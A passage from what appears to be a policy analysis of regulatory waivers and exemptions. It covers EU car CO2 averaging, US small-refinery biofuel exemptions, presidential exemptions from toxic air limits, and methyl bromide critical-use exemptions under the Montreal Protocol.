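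Koichiro Ito and James Sallee found this response in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2018), which showed that Japanese cars bunched at the weights where the target became easier. Unlike bunching at an emission limit, this bunching is itself good evidence of gaming, because drivers have no reason to want a car that weighs just enough to qualify for an easier target. The excess of cars at those weights therefore measures the distortion fairly directly.

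The weight allowance builds relief into the rule's formula by giving heavier cars an easier target. A manufacturer whose car is just below a weight step can add weight to qualify for that target without a regulator's approval.

### Europe's three-year average

The European limits were due to tighten by 2025, and carmakers again asked for relief. The limits apply to the average emissions of all the new cars a manufacturer sells in a year, and a manufacturer that exceeds its target pays an "excess emissions premium". In June 2025 the EU adopted an amendment to the compliance rules, which the European Parliament describes in *Additional flexibility as regards the calculation of manufacturers’ compliance* (2025). Under the amendment, the EU would compare a manufacturer's average over 2025, 2026 and 2027 with its targets for the period instead of checking each year separately, according to the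 Council statement reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *CO2 emissions in cars*.

The official recitals in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2025)136* (2025) state that the change responded to stakeholders' request for more flexibility. Companies do not have to prove hardship or show that the technology is unavailable, as applicants had to in 1972. Relief is automatic and applies to everyone, which removes any reason to fail a test on purpose and any scope for favouritism. However, companies that have no difficulty complying receive the same relief as those that are struggling to comply.

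Supporters can argue that the amendment changes when carmakers must comply but not how far they must cut emissions. Fuels & Lubes' *EU proposes flexibility in CO2 emission standards for 2025-2027* reports that the European Commission, which proposed the amendment, wanted to add flexibility without lowering its ambition. A manufacturer may exceed its limit in 2025 or 2026 but must make up the difference by the end of 2027, and the penalties remain. Sales of new models come in bursts, so without the amendment, a company with a cheap electric car due in 2027 could pay a large penalty for 2025 with money it needed to launch that car.

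Whether the change is climate-neutral depends on what the company would have done without it. For example, a manufacturer might have a target of 100 grams per kilometre and the same sales every year.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Average | Result with yearly checks | Result with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 110 | 105 | 85 | 100 | Pays in 2025 and 2026 | Pays nothing |
| Path B | 100 | 100 | 85 | 95 | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |

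If the company would have followed path A and paid the premiums under yearly checks, averaging saves it money without changing emissions. If yearly checks would have made it follow path B, averaging lets it sell dirtier cars in the first two years without penalty. The supporters' claim that ambition is unchanged is therefore true of the target, but emissions may be higher.

The objection from International Harvester applies here too. A carmaker that spent heavily to be ready for 2025 now competes with rivals that can postpone the expense. Unlike a plain postponement of the deadline, this arrangement lets a carmaker with good results in the early years relax later, but that is worth little to a company that has already converted its factories.

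The larger risk comes at the end of the period. A company whose emissions are above its target for two years has to get well below it in the third, and compliance is judged only after that. If several large manufacturers are far behind in 2027, the EU will have to either impose very large premiums on major employers or grant more relief. Carmakers can foresee that choice, as the industry in Yao's analysis could. As of October 2026, the averaging period has more than a year left, and a manufacturer that is above its target has not yet broken the rule.

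## Biofuel quotas in the United States: the hardship exemption for small refineries

American refiners and fuel importers must ensure that the country's petrol and diesel contain a minimum volume of renewable fuel, such as ethanol made from maize. Congress created this quota, the Renewable Fuel Standard, in 2005 and enlarged it in 2007. Each year the EPA converts the national volume into a percentage, and a refinery's obligation is that percentage of the fuel it makes.

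Many refineries have no equipment for blending, so the law uses tradable credits called Renewable Identification Numbers, or RINs. A producer attaches a RIN to each gallon of renewable fuel. Whoever blends that gallon into ordinary fuel can detach the RIN and sell it. Refineries prove compliance by surrendering enough RINs to the EPA. A refinery can keep spare RINs for one more year, when they may cover up to a fifth of its obligation, before they expire.

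A refinery that processes no more than 75,000 barrels of crude oil a day, averaged over a calendar year, can ask the EPA to exempt it because of "disproportionate economic hardship". The limit applies to the plant, whatever the size of the company that owns it. EPA acknowledges in its *August 31, 2026 Decisions on Petitions for RFS Small Refinery Exemptions* (2026) that many small refineries belong to large multinationals, and the list of recipients includes a Chevron plant in Salt Lake City. The number of barrels a plant processes is therefore at best a loose proxy for the ability to bear the cost.

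### From blanket relief to yearly petitions

Congress exempted every small refinery until 2011 and told the Department of Energy to study whether the quota would cause them disproportionate hardship. The department concluded in 2009 that it would not, since any refinery could buy credits in a competitive market. Congress told it to repeat the study and to consult the refineries this time. The second study, in 2011, assumed that refineries buying credits might pay more than those earning them by blending. By the EPA's count, it found hardship at 14 refineries, which were exempted for two more years. To be exempt for any year from 2013 onwards, a refinery has had to file a new petition.

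The 2011 study also produced a scoring sheet with two parts. One compares the refinery's burden with the industry average, using measures such as access to credit and profit margins. The other rates the risk that compliance would impair the refinery's viability. At first a refinery needed a high score on both parts. In December 2015 members of Congress directed the department to recommend a 50 per cent exemption for a high score on either. They added that a refinery could suffer disproportionate hardship and still make a profit.

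The EPA then read the statute as allowing either a full exemption or none. For 2018 it gave full exemptions even to refineries for which the department had recommended a half exemption. *Renewable Fuel Standard* (2022), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, shows that the results changed sharply.

| Compliance year | Granted | Denied | Ineligible or withdrawn |
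|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 2014 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| 2015 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 2016 | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| 2017 | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| 2018 | 31 | 6 | 5 |
| 2019–2021, as decided in 2022 | 0 | All | – |

The number of petitions tripled, from 14 for 2015 to 42 for 2018. A refinery, a law firm and a biofuel group all told GAO that the generous decisions for 2016 had encouraged more refineries to apply. The 31 exemptions for 2018 covered more than 13 billion of the 207 billion gallons of petrol and diesel the country produced that year.

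In 2022 the EPA reversed course and denied 105 petitions from 39 refineries. It reasoned that refineries recover the cost of credits from their customers, so the quota could not cause any of them hardship. The denials covered 31 petitions for 2018 that the agency had already granted. Full compliance for 2018 would have required another 1.4 billion credits, and the EPA feared that the sudden demand would severely disrupt the market, so it told the refineries to file corrected reports but did not make them surrender the credits.

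### What the courts decided

In January 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA could extend an exemption only if the refinery had held one in every earlier year. Several refineries responded by petitioning for exemptions for years long past, including years for which they had never sought one, to fill the gaps in their records. The EPA denied all these "gap-filling" petitions, partly because the refineries had already complied for those years. The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court in 2021, so a refinery with a gap can still apply for an extension.

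The Supreme Court's 2025 decision was about which court should hear these disputes. Refineries had challenged the 2022 denials in several regional courts, including the Fifth Circuit, which overturned some of the denials. The Supreme Court sent such cases to the D.C. Circuit, which had decided International Harvester half a century earlier.

In 2024, that court had already thrown out most of the EPA's 2022 denials. It held that the EPA had considered only the cost of compliance, although the statute also required it to consider "other economic factors". The court also found that the quota did not have to be the sole cause of a refinery's hardship, and that the evidence did not show that each refinery had recovered the full cost of its credits.

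The EPA has returned to using the Department of Energy's scoring sheet. A refinery that scores high on both parts now generally gets a full exemption, and one that scores high on only one part gets a half exemption. In August 2025, the EPA announced decisions on a backlog of 175 petitions from 38 refineries, some of them for 2016 (EPA, 2025). It granted full exemptions for 63 petitions and half exemptions for 77, denied 28 and found 7 ineligible.

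On 31 August 2026 the EPA decided 34 petitions for 2025. It granted 18 in full and 11 in part, at 50%, denied 3 and found 2 ineligible. The 29 exemptions were worth 1.76 billion credits, compared with the 990 million the EPA had forecast. EPA (2026) attributed the difference to more applicants and changes in their finances.

The agency now presumes that a refinery's score is correct unless other facts compel a different result. It reviewed such facts for the 2025 petitions, and they changed none of the outcomes. Congress wrote a hardship waiver that depends on judgement, but in practice the agency now grants it almost by formula.

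This makes decisions depend heavily on the formula. GAO called the 2011 study "critically flawed" because the department had collected no comparable data from larger refineries, which are needed to tell whether a hardship is disproportionate. The department had never scored five of its sixteen measures. It had no written guidance for three others, and those three determined half of each recommendation. In 2022 EPA officials told GAO they did not plan to use the scores again. The department has since explained its scoring more fully and is now reviewing how it uses the method.

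### Late decisions and the gamble on credits

The EPA has 90 days to decide a petition. The auditors found that it missed this deadline in 190 of 214 decisions (89 per cent) for the years 2013 to 2021. Some petitions arrived incomplete, but that cannot explain all the delay. After the Department of Energy finished its scoring, the EPA still took an average of 132 days to decide petitions for 2018 and more than 700 days for 2019.

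Neither agency had written procedures for the programme. EPA officials said they wrote none at first because they expected the programme to last only a couple of years. Later, court rulings and new priorities kept changing their approach. Representatives of 11 refineries told the auditors that they could not work out why their petitions received the scores they did.

The EPA also asked for three quarters of financial results from the year in question, so it could not begin its review before October. Even an on-time decision would come after the year had ended, and many decisions came near or after the usual 31 March compliance deadline. A refinery therefore had to guess whether it would need credits.

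Some refineries bought credits throughout the year as if they expected the EPA to refuse an exemption. One of these received an exemption in 2017, ten business days before its credits expired, and lost $16 million on them. According to representatives of four refineries, others bought nothing and counted on an exemption. If the EPA refused, they had to buy credits in a hurry. The EPA's habit of deciding petitions in batches hurt both groups, because many refineries were then selling credits at the same time after grants, or buying them at the same time after denials.

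For 2016 to 2018 the EPA granted 85 of the 93 petitions it decided, about 91 per cent. In Kleit's model of early compliance, firms do less than a third of the worthwhile preparation when relief is that likely. Refineries may have behaved similarly, but the one that spoke to GAO about investment gave a slightly different reason. It said small refineries cannot predict who will get an exemption, so they avoid big projects for blending more renewable fuel because they might not earn the money back. A record of strict decisions would presumably have encouraged such projects.

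Late exemptions also favour refineries that have not yet complied. When the EPA exempts a refinery that has already surrendered its credits, it returns the same credits, and any from before 2024 have expired and are nearly worthless. An exempted refinery that still owes credits for an old year is spared the cost of supplying them. The EPA considered issuing new credits to the refineries that had already complied, but decided against it. It estimated that doing so for its 2025 decisions and those of early August 2026 would have put about 3.3 billion new credits on the market. That would have lowered prices and discouraged investment in renewable fuel.

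The EPA accepted some of the audit's criticism and agreed that the timing of its decisions had made credit prices more volatile. It insisted that it already had policies and procedures, but promised to document them better. The auditors replied that the number of exemptions had swung far more widely than conditions in the fuel market, and the table above supports them. The agency also expected less volatility because it had begun to forecast exemptions when setting the quota. Its forecast at the time was zero, so this would reduce volatility only if the agency granted no exemptions.

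### Does the quota cause hardship at all?

The EPA's strongest objection was its long-standing argument that refineries pass the cost of credits on to their customers. If a refinery owes one credit for every ten gallons and a credit costs $1, it spends 10 cents a gallon on credits. Competing refineries have the same cost, so the market price of fuel rises by 10 cents and the refinery gets its money back.

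According to the EPA, refineries that blend ethanol bear the same cost as those that buy credits. A company that blends ethanol obtains a credit, but competition forces it to sell the blended fuel at a discount equal to the credit's value.

If this is right, an exemption gives the refinery extra profit. Other refineries still need credits, which keeps the market price up, and the exempt refinery sells at that price without having to buy credits. The table continues the example, on the assumption that an exemption is too small to move the market price.

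| Rise in the local fuel price | Result if the refinery complies | Result if it is exempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents a gallon | 0 | Gains 10 cents |
| 6 cents | Loses 4 cents | Gains 6 cents |
| None | Loses 10 cents | 0 |

The exemption is worth 10 cents a gallon in every row. That exactly offsets the refinery's loss if it can pass on none of the cost, and exceeds the loss if it can pass on some.

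There is good evidence that refineries pass on the cost of credits in large markets. Several studies found that fuel prices in places such as New York, Chicago and the Gulf Coast rose by the full cost of credits, although the results for Los Angeles were inconclusive. One study covered all refineries and found no significant difference between small and large ones, but it could not identify the small ones perfectly. In 2025 the D.C. Circuit agreed that refineries generally pass these costs on.

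The refineries' best argument is that what is true of refineries in general may not be true of them. Many sell in remote local markets that no one has studied closely, and the EPA admits that it lacks the detailed price data to settle the question for each refinery. But remoteness could also help a refinery, which can raise its prices more easily if few competitors can reach its customers.

GAO challenged the EPA's assumption that everyone pays the same price for credits. It compared trades between companies of very different sizes and found that the smaller company got a price 2.4 per cent worse on average. In the example, that adds about a quarter of a cent per gallon. The EPA found similar differences in its own preliminary analysis but considered them too small to matter for hardship. GAO, after correcting an error in its draft that greatly overstated the gap, replied that an average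 could hide refineries in much worse positions. That is possible, but the available figures better support the EPA's view.

Timing can create a larger difference, because a refinery recovers the credit price on the day it sells fuel but may pay much more or much less if it waits until the deadline to buy credits. The EPA used to assume that a sensible refinery buys credits steadily as it sells fuel, but the D.C. Circuit ruled that the agency could not hold refineries to this because the law lets them choose when to buy. A refinery can therefore put off buying credits in the hope of an exemption and then, if the price has risen, cite the higher price as a hardship.

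The scoring sheet measures the threat to a refinery's viability using the full cost of credits and assumes that the refinery passes none of it on to customers. The EPA concedes that this probably overstates the true cost, but uses the method because it cannot work out how much of the cost refineries pass on in every market where a small refinery sells fuel.

### What refineries gain by staying small

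Ethanol credits cost $2.07 each on the afternoon of the August 2026 decisions, according to BIC Magazine's *EPA grants 1.76 billion biofuel exemptions, weighs shifting obligations to larger refiners*. At about $2 per credit, the 29 exemptions were worth about $3.5 billion, or $120 million each on average. The exact value depends on the type of credit, but is clearly large enough to influence how a refinery near the size limit operates.

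A refinery that processes 76,000 barrels a day would give up 365,000 barrels a year by cutting to 75,000. If it could then expect an exemption of average value, the cut would be profitable unless the refinery earned more than about $330 on each of those barrels, far above any normal refining margin. With only a one-in-five chance of an exemption, the cut would still be worthwhile at a margin of $60 a barrel. The refinery has to be within the limit in the year for which it seeks relief, so it can decide each year whether to cut.

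One applicant went over the 75,000-barrel limit in 2025, and the EPA rejected its petition for that reason. Evidently it either did not try to stay below the limit or misjudged its output. We can infer little about other refineries from one case, and the EPA keeps the refinery-specific parts of its decisions confidential. An outsider would need each plant's yearly throughput to see whether refineries bunch just below the limit.

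Changing what counts as one refinery could bring a plant under the size limit, but changing its owner would not, because the definition ignores ownership. Two neighbouring plants that each process 50,000 barrels a day would both count as small if the EPA treated them separately, but not if it treated them as one refinery.

The history requirement is harder to get around. An applicant must have received the original blanket exemption, for which the EPA required a letter certifying the refinery's size. The other ineligible applicant in August 2026 had once been small enough but had never sent the letter. This requirement excludes new entrants, whatever their hardship, so nobody can build or shrink a refinery today to join the programme.

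### Who pays for a waived quota

An exemption can reduce the national quota or leave it intact for others to fill, depending on how the EPA sets the percentage. Suppose the country makes 1,000 gallons of fuel and the quota is 100 credits, so each refinery owes 10 per cent. If the EPA later exempts refineries that together make 50 gallons, the rest surrender only 95 credits. If the EPA foresees the exemption, it can divide the 100 credits by the remaining 950 gallons and set the percentage at about 10.5 per cent. Otherwise, it can add the missing 5 credits to a later year's quota. Shifting the waived volume to other refiners in this way is called reallocation.

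Before 2020, every exemption reduced the quota. The EPA then adopted a method for forecasting exemptions from the average of the past three years. In August 2025 it decided a large backlog of petitions for years whose percentages it had already set, so in September it proposed adding either half or all of the volumes waived for 2023 to 2025 to the quotas for 2026 and 2027. The final rule, EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026), set the share at 70 per cent. The agency wanted to prevent the old exemptions from cutting demand for biofuel, but also to leave some spare credits in circulation so that the market would work smoothly.

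The rule had to use a forecast for 2025. According to Mondaq (2026), a site that publishes law firms' briefings, the EPA reallocated 70 per cent of the 990 million credits it expected to waive and said it would not revise the figure once it knew the actual number. Five months later, when waivers had exceeded the forecast by 770 million credits, it reversed course and promised to reallocate all of the difference.

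The next table shows what each approach means for the 1.76 billion credits waived for 2025, assuming a constant credit price of $2. In practice, a larger quota would raise that price.

| Approach | Credits shifted to other refiners | Cost to them | Credits no one has to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reallocation | 0 | 0 | 1,760 million |
| 70% of the forecast (the rule of March 2026) | 693 million | $1.4 billion | 1,067 million |
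| 70% of the actual volume | 1,232 million | $2.5 billion | 528 million |
| 70% of the forecast and 100% of the excess (the plan of August 2026) | 1,463 million | $2.9 billion | 297 million |
| 100% of the actual volume | 1,760 million | $3.5 billion | 0 |

The EPA published its proposal in October 2026. AgriNews' *EPA proposes reallocation of SRE volumes* (2026) says the proposal reallocates 100 per cent of the waived volume. If the proposal follows the August plan, the true share is about 83 per cent, because the remaining 30 per cent of the original forecast stays waived.

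Without reallocation, exemptions hurt biofuel producers and the farmers who supply them, because lower demand for credits weakens the incentive to blend. The last column of the table is an upper limit on the damage, since exempt refineries may keep blending or sell to companies that do. Refineries without an exemption benefit a little because credits become cheaper.

With full reallocation, biofuel producers keep their market and other refiners surrender the extra credits. If those refiners can pass on the cost, drivers pay it. Exempt refineries gain even more, because the higher quota raises the price they receive for fuel while they still owe nothing. Reallocation undoes the harm to the quota's purpose but doesn't make unjustified exemptions less attractive. A company such as Chevron can get relief for a small refinery while facing a larger bill for its big ones.

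The American Petroleum Institute, which represents the oil industry, opposed both the size of the exemptions and the plan to reallocate them. The head of the ethanol producers' association, quoted in BIC Magazine's *EPA proposes full reallocation of refinery biofuel exemptions* (2026), thought most of the exemptions unjustified but welcomed a plan that would help offset the lost demand. Reallocation therefore gives farmers less reason to fight a weak hardship claim and gives more reason to rival refiners, who know the business much better. But their knowledge is of limited use while the evidence behind each petition remains confidential.

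The proposal would either split the extra volume evenly between 2026 and 2027 or put all of it in 2027. Putting it all in 2027 would raise that year's quota of about 26 billion credits by 3 per cent. Splitting it is harder to defend. The EPA is accepting comments until 4 December 2026, so it could hardly finish the rule before the 2026 compliance year is nearly over. By then refiners will have sold almost all of that year's fuel, and they cannot go back and charge more for it. Unless fuel prices had already risen in anticipation, refiners would have to absorb the cost, contrary to the EPA's theory of credit costs.

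## Toxic air limits in the United States: the presidential exemption

Under section 112 of the Clean Air Act, the EPA limits hazardous air pollutants such as mercury, benzene and ethylene oxide. The President decides whether to waive these limits, without a scoring sheet like the one on which small refineries must show hardship.

The EPA must review these limits periodically and tighten them if better controls are effective and affordable. In 2024 it tightened them for nine kinds of plant, including coal-fired power stations, copper smelters and the warehouses that sterilise medical devices with ethylene oxide. Lipton and Joselow (2026) report in *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass* that the agency's researchers had found this gas to be 30 to 60 times as carcinogenic as previously thought. The 2024 rule for chemical manufacturers (the HON rule) required more than 200 plants to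 cut emissions of ethylene oxide and chloroprene and to measure six toxic gases at their fences. The EPA expected the rule to reduce cancer risk in nearby communities by 96 per cent, according to *Texas Environmental Justice Advocacy Services v. Trump*, a case page from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), one of the groups now suing over the exemptions.

### A power that no president had used

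Section 112(i)(4) allows the President to exempt any plant from any of these limits for up to two years if he determines that "the technology to implement such standard is not available" and that the exemption is "in the national security interests of the United States". He can renew an exemption, and he must report each one to Congress.

The clause dates from 1970. Congress also offered carmakers a one-year suspension of their emission limits that year, but it wrote that provision much more carefully.

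| | Suspension for carmakers | Exemption from toxic air limits |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The head of the EPA | The President |
| Who shows that technology is unavailable | The applicant, with a National Academy of Sciences study as a check | The President determines it |
| Must the applicant have tried to comply? | Yes, in good faith | No |
| Time limit for the decision | 60 days | None |
| Length of relief | One year | Two years, renewable |
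| Outside check | An appeals court | A report to Congress; the parties dispute whether courts have a role |

No president used the exemption power before 2025, according to an environmental lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s New Use of Exemptions to Aid Steel Faces Legal Hurdles*. Even without a presidential exemption, the EPA can give plants up to three years to meet a new limit, and one more year if they need it.

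### From inbox to proclamation

On 12 March 2025 the EPA announced that it would reconsider all nine rules, and it invited plants to explain why they qualified for an exemption in the meantime. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Invites Regulated Industries to Apply for Exemption* dates the agency's web page on the exemptions to 24 March. The page gave an email address and a deadline of 31 March. On 25 March one EPA lawyer emailed another that the page appeared to have gone live the day before (Anderson and Kerr, 2025), which suggests that at least some of the agency's lawyers had no warning.

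Taft's *EPA Announces a New Initiative for Clean Air Act Section 112* explained to the law firm's clients that a company had to name the limits it wanted to be exempt from and give details of its plant. The company also had to say why the plant met both conditions. The EPA forwarded the requests to the White House, and the President announced his decisions in proclamations with lists of exempt plants attached.

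ProPublica's *Trump exempted some of the biggest polluters from air quality rules* draws on at least 3,000 pages of these emails. One came from a Pennsylvania power plant that burns coal waste and uses much of its electricity to mine bitcoin. The plant's manager argued that cheap compliance with environmental rules mattered "for the security of the United States". The President approved the request 11 days later.

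The White House did not ask the EPA's scientists for advice. Lipton and Joselow found documents showing that Aaron Szabo, the political appointee who heads the EPA's air office, helped handle the requests, although an agency spokesperson told ProPublica that the EPA "played no role in the determinations". Szabo had earlier lobbied for a trade group of medical-device companies, which depend on the sterilisers that were asking for exemptions.

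The exemptions reached several industries. The American Public Power Association describes the EPA's first list of exempted power plants, which gave no reasons for individual plants. NRDC's *Air Alliance Houston et al. v. Donald Trump et al* covers the proclamations of July 2025, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Greater Birmingham Alliance to Stop Pollution v. Trump* covers the exemptions for coke ovens. Saad's *Pair of Kentucky chemical plants exempted from EPA rule* (2026) covers the most recent round.

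| Industry | Date | Plants exempted | Share of the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal-fired power | April 2025 | 47 on the first list | Nearly a third |
| Chemicals | July 2025 | 52 | Nearly a quarter |
| Medical sterilisers | July 2025 | 41 | Nearly half |
| Taconite (a low-grade iron ore) | July 2025 | Every plant | All |
| Copper smelting | October 2025 | Freeport-McMoRan's Arizona smelter | One of several |
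| Coke ovens | November 2025 | 11 | All |
| Chemicals | July 2026 | 20 | Just under a tenth |

In May 2026 ProPublica counted more than 180 exempt facilities in 38 states and Puerto Rico. By late October, Lipton and Joselow counted 202 in 39 states and Puerto Rico. About 3.3 million people live within three miles of at least one of them. ProPublica found few signs that the administration had refused requests, although it had not published its decisions on tyre factories, lime plants, or iron and steel works. Steel mills got relief separately, through a rule that the EPA itself issued.

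More than 70 of the facilities in the May count, or about two in five, had faced formal enforcement action by the EPA in the previous five years. Such a record evidently did not prevent a plant from getting an exemption, but showing that the process favoured offenders would require the same figure for plants that received no exemption.

### The administration's case

The administration argues that the 2024 rules endangered essential industries. Saad reports that President Trump wrote in the July 2026 proclamation that exemptions would keep a "robust domestic chemical industry" and reduce dependence on foreign manufacturers. The taconite proclamation cited domestic steel capacity as a justification, according to Law360's *Trump Air Emissions Carveouts Cloud The Regulatory Picture* (2025). For coal plants, the administration cited the need for reliable and affordable electricity. The White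 House also argued that the rules could force plants to close or make huge investments that might not achieve compliance, according to KBIA's *Communities worry for their health after Trump weakens pollution limits* (2026).

A temporary exemption would be sensible if a limit would close half the country's steriliser capacity, because hospitals could run short of sterile equipment. This reasoning covers only plants that would otherwise close or cut production, and the administration has not published a finding that any individual plant would do so. Lipton and Joselow reviewed more than 10,000 pages of government documents and found little detail to support the industry's security claims.

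Some applicants didn't really argue that the technology was unavailable. Freeport-McMoRan wrote that the copper rule would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars and barely reduce emissions. The EPA had estimated that the rule would cut smelters' emissions of toxic metals, mainly lead and arsenic, by nearly half. Either side could be right, but they disagree about whether the rule is worth its cost, which the EPA had spent almost two and a half years considering before it issued the final version.

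Evidence from other plants also casts doubt on the President's declaration that the technology did not exist in a commercially viable form. Chemical plants without an exemption still had to meet the July 2026 deadline, as a Kentucky lawyer pointed out to Saad, and several utilities had said publicly that they were already installing controls to meet the new limits. The administration can plausibly reply that sites differ, so equipment that works at one plant may not be available to another, but that is a reason to examine plants one at a time.

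### Relief until the rule is gone

The mercury limits for power plants were due to take effect in July 2027, and the exemptions would have postponed them to July 2029. The EPA repealed the new limits before July 2027, so the exempt plants never needed the extra time. The exemptions still mattered, because from April 2025 the owners knew they could delay spending on pollution controls. Tan and Opheim (2025) record in *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump* a claim from the coal-plant lawsuit that government documents linked the exemptions to an end of investment in pollution control.

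Ameren, which owns Missouri's largest coal plant, told KBIA that the approach had protected customers from paying for work that "ultimately proved unnecessary". The work was unnecessary only because the EPA repealed the rule. This resembles regulatory hold-up, except that the regulator wanted to give way. A utility that had prepared for the deadline had paid for equipment that its exempt competitors did not need.

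The chemical rule may follow. Yale E360's *Trump is unraveling a hard-won rule to reduce toxic pollution* (2026) reports that the EPA planned to propose a rewrite in autumn 2026 and that the government has rescinded, revised or reconsidered all nine rules. The Clean Air Act lets the EPA suspend a rule for no more than three months while reconsidering it, but the President's exemptions gave the plants that asked a much longer suspension.

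### What the courts may examine

Environmental and community groups have filed five lawsuits. The chemical-plant case is the most developed, and the main arguments appear in the Justice Department's *Defendants' Reply Memorandum in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

| The plaintiffs' objection | The government's reply |
|---|---|
| The President did not say which technology was missing for which limit | The act does not require him to say, or to compile any evidence |
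| He exempted nearly a quarter of an industry from a whole rule at once | Congress let him exempt "any" plant from "any" standard |
| Many of the duties are working practices, such as checking for leaks more often | "Technology" includes processes and techniques |
| Many plants already have the equipment | This is a question of fact that Congress left to the President |
| Companies simply wanted more time, and the EPA may give them only one extra year | A separate paragraph lets the President give two |

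The government has a good point about the word "any", which makes it hard to argue that the President may exempt only a handful of plants. Its reply on working practices is weaker. If checking for leaks counts as a technology, the President has to claim it is unavailable, but a plant that already checks for leaks can presumably check more often.

The government's main argument is that the act provides no way to challenge the President's decision, which would make most of these points irrelevant. If a court allows a challenge anyway, the government says, it can review only whether he made a determination, and the proclamations show that he did. The plaintiffs would have to prove that he acted plainly beyond his powers, an attempt that the Supreme Court has compared to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football.

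The plaintiffs also have trouble finding someone to sue. The government argues that courts cannot order the President to withdraw a discretionary decision. It says they also cannot order the EPA to stop carrying out the exemptions, because these take effect without any action by the agency. The government concedes that opponents could go to an appeals court if the EPA later took a final action that relied on an exemption. Otherwise it regards Congress as the proper check, and it calls the power minor and lasting "at most two years". But the EPA tells companies on its web page *Clean Air Act Section 112 Presidential Exemption Information* that an exemption can be extended for two more years and renewed.

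In March 2026 a judge joined four of the cases, on chemical plants, coke ovens, taconite and sterilisers, to settle the legal questions they share. The four cases then passed to another judge, Paul Friedman, who already had the coal-plant case. In November 2025 he had refused to reconsider an earlier decision in that case, although twelve states supported the plaintiffs. As of late October 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether the exemptions are lawful. The delay favours the exempt plants, which need relief only until the EPA finishes rewriting the rules.

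The D.C. Circuit has questioned a similar justification under another law. In September 2026 it rejected a Department of Energy order that had kept a Michigan coal plant open past its planned closure. Grist's *A federal judge just told Trump there's no ‘emergency'* reports that the department had cited the threat of power cuts and demand from data centres, and that the court described the department's emergency power as a narrow last resort. The ruling may encourage the plaintiffs in the exemption cases, but it concerned a department's order, whereas the government's strongest defences in those cases depend on the President himself having made the decision.

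### Why two conditions protected so little

A waiver with two conditions should be harder to get than one with a single condition. Suppose 100 plants apply and none deserves relief. An engineer checks whether the technology exists and wrongly believes 20 of them. A defence official separately checks the security claims and also wrongly believes 20. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 4 plants pass both checks.

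| Who judges the two conditions | Undeserving plants that get relief |
|---|---|
| Two officials, independently | 4 |
| One official, who believes the same 20 plants on both points | 20 |
| One official, who wants to relieve the whole industry | 100 |

The second condition helps only if the person judging both might accept one claim and reject the other. President Trump judged both, and he did not have to show his evidence for either. He had campaigned for deregulation and ordered it before the requests arrived.

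National security is an especially easy ground to stretch because almost any large industry supplies something that the armed forces, hospitals or the power grid use. A strict technology condition could have compensated for this, because engineers can determine whether a filter or a leak detector exists, and the EPA had considered that question when it wrote the rules. The government replies that the agency's predictions may be wrong. They sometimes are, as with the catalytic converters, but the judges in that case could compare the EPA's figures with the carmakers' test results.

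Combining the two conditions may have weakened the technology condition. Courts traditionally defer to presidents on security, and the government now asks for the same deference on whether pollution controls are available. If it wins, the technology condition will limit the President no more than the security condition does, even though an independent engineer could check whether it is met.

Applying also took little effort. Companies could do it by email and, unlike carmakers in 1973, did not have to accept stricter interim limits in return. Even so, only about a third of the plants under the chemical rule have received exemptions, assuming that the 20 in the latest round were all new. Some of the others may have been ready to comply, missed the short deadline or disliked the publicity. The emails cannot show which, because they come only from companies that applied.

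### Temporary turbines near Memphis

The AI company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has avoided a permit requirement without any presidential decision. It uses 69 gas turbines at its data centre in Southaven, Mississippi. The state's environmental regulator told the company that the turbines needed no permits because they were temporary, and maintains that they comply with state rules. "Temporary" is a poor proxy for harm, since a turbine pollutes as much per hour whether or not its owner plans to remove it. If the state is right, a company could assemble a large power station from temporary units and run it without a permit. The NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, sued under the Clean Air Act and asked the court to stop the turbines until the company has gone through the state's permitting process. The federal government sought to join the case on the company's side and have it dismissed, arguing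 that enforcement belonged to the EPA. Planetizen's *Trump does not have free reign to dismiss Clean Air Act violations* (2026) reports that in October Judge Debra Brown let the government join but refused to dismiss the suit, because Congress meant individuals to be able to sue even when governments decline to enforce the act. She has not yet decided whether the turbines need permits.

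## Methyl bromide: an exemption that shrank to almost nothing

Methyl bromide is a colourless, odourless gas that kills insects, fungi and weeds. For much of the twentieth century, growers injected it into the soil before planting strawberries and vegetables, and port and warehouse operators used it to kill pests in stored goods. It is poisonous to people and damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting substances, required developed countries to stop producing and importing it by 2005, and developing countries to do so by 2015.

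The treaty's "critical use exemption" works as a waiver, because officials judge each case and approve an amount for a particular year. Governments approved over 16,000 tonnes of methyl bromide for 2005 and less than 3 tonnes for 2025.

### What applicants had to show

The conditions date from 1997 and appear in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6*, published by the United Nations office that serves the treaty. A government may call a use critical only if:

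- losing the gas would cause "a significant market disruption";
- users have no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment and suits their crops and circumstances.

Even then, the country may produce or import the gas only if:

- users have taken all feasible steps to reduce their use and emissions;
- existing stocks cannot supply enough gas of the right quality;
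- the country is making an appropriate effort to test substitutes, bring them to market and get them approved.

For developed countries, the last condition requires a working research programme. A country seeking a methyl bromide exemption had to describe its research each time it applied, whereas American carmakers had to show good faith only once.

In the United States, growers applied to the EPA for an exemption, and the government decided which uses to nominate. A technical committee reviewed the nomination, the treaty's member countries set an amount by vote at their annual meeting, and the EPA issued a rule allowing production. According to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, each round took up to three years. EPA's *List of Critical Uses* limited the exemption to specific crops, places and conditions, such as melons and related crops in seven south-eastern states where fields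 had a moderate to severe infestation of nutsedge, a stubborn weed.

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/7* separately allows a country to use up to 20 tonnes in an emergency after simply notifying the secretariat. The experts then judge the use by the critical-use criteria and report to the next meeting.

### How the reviewers cut a request

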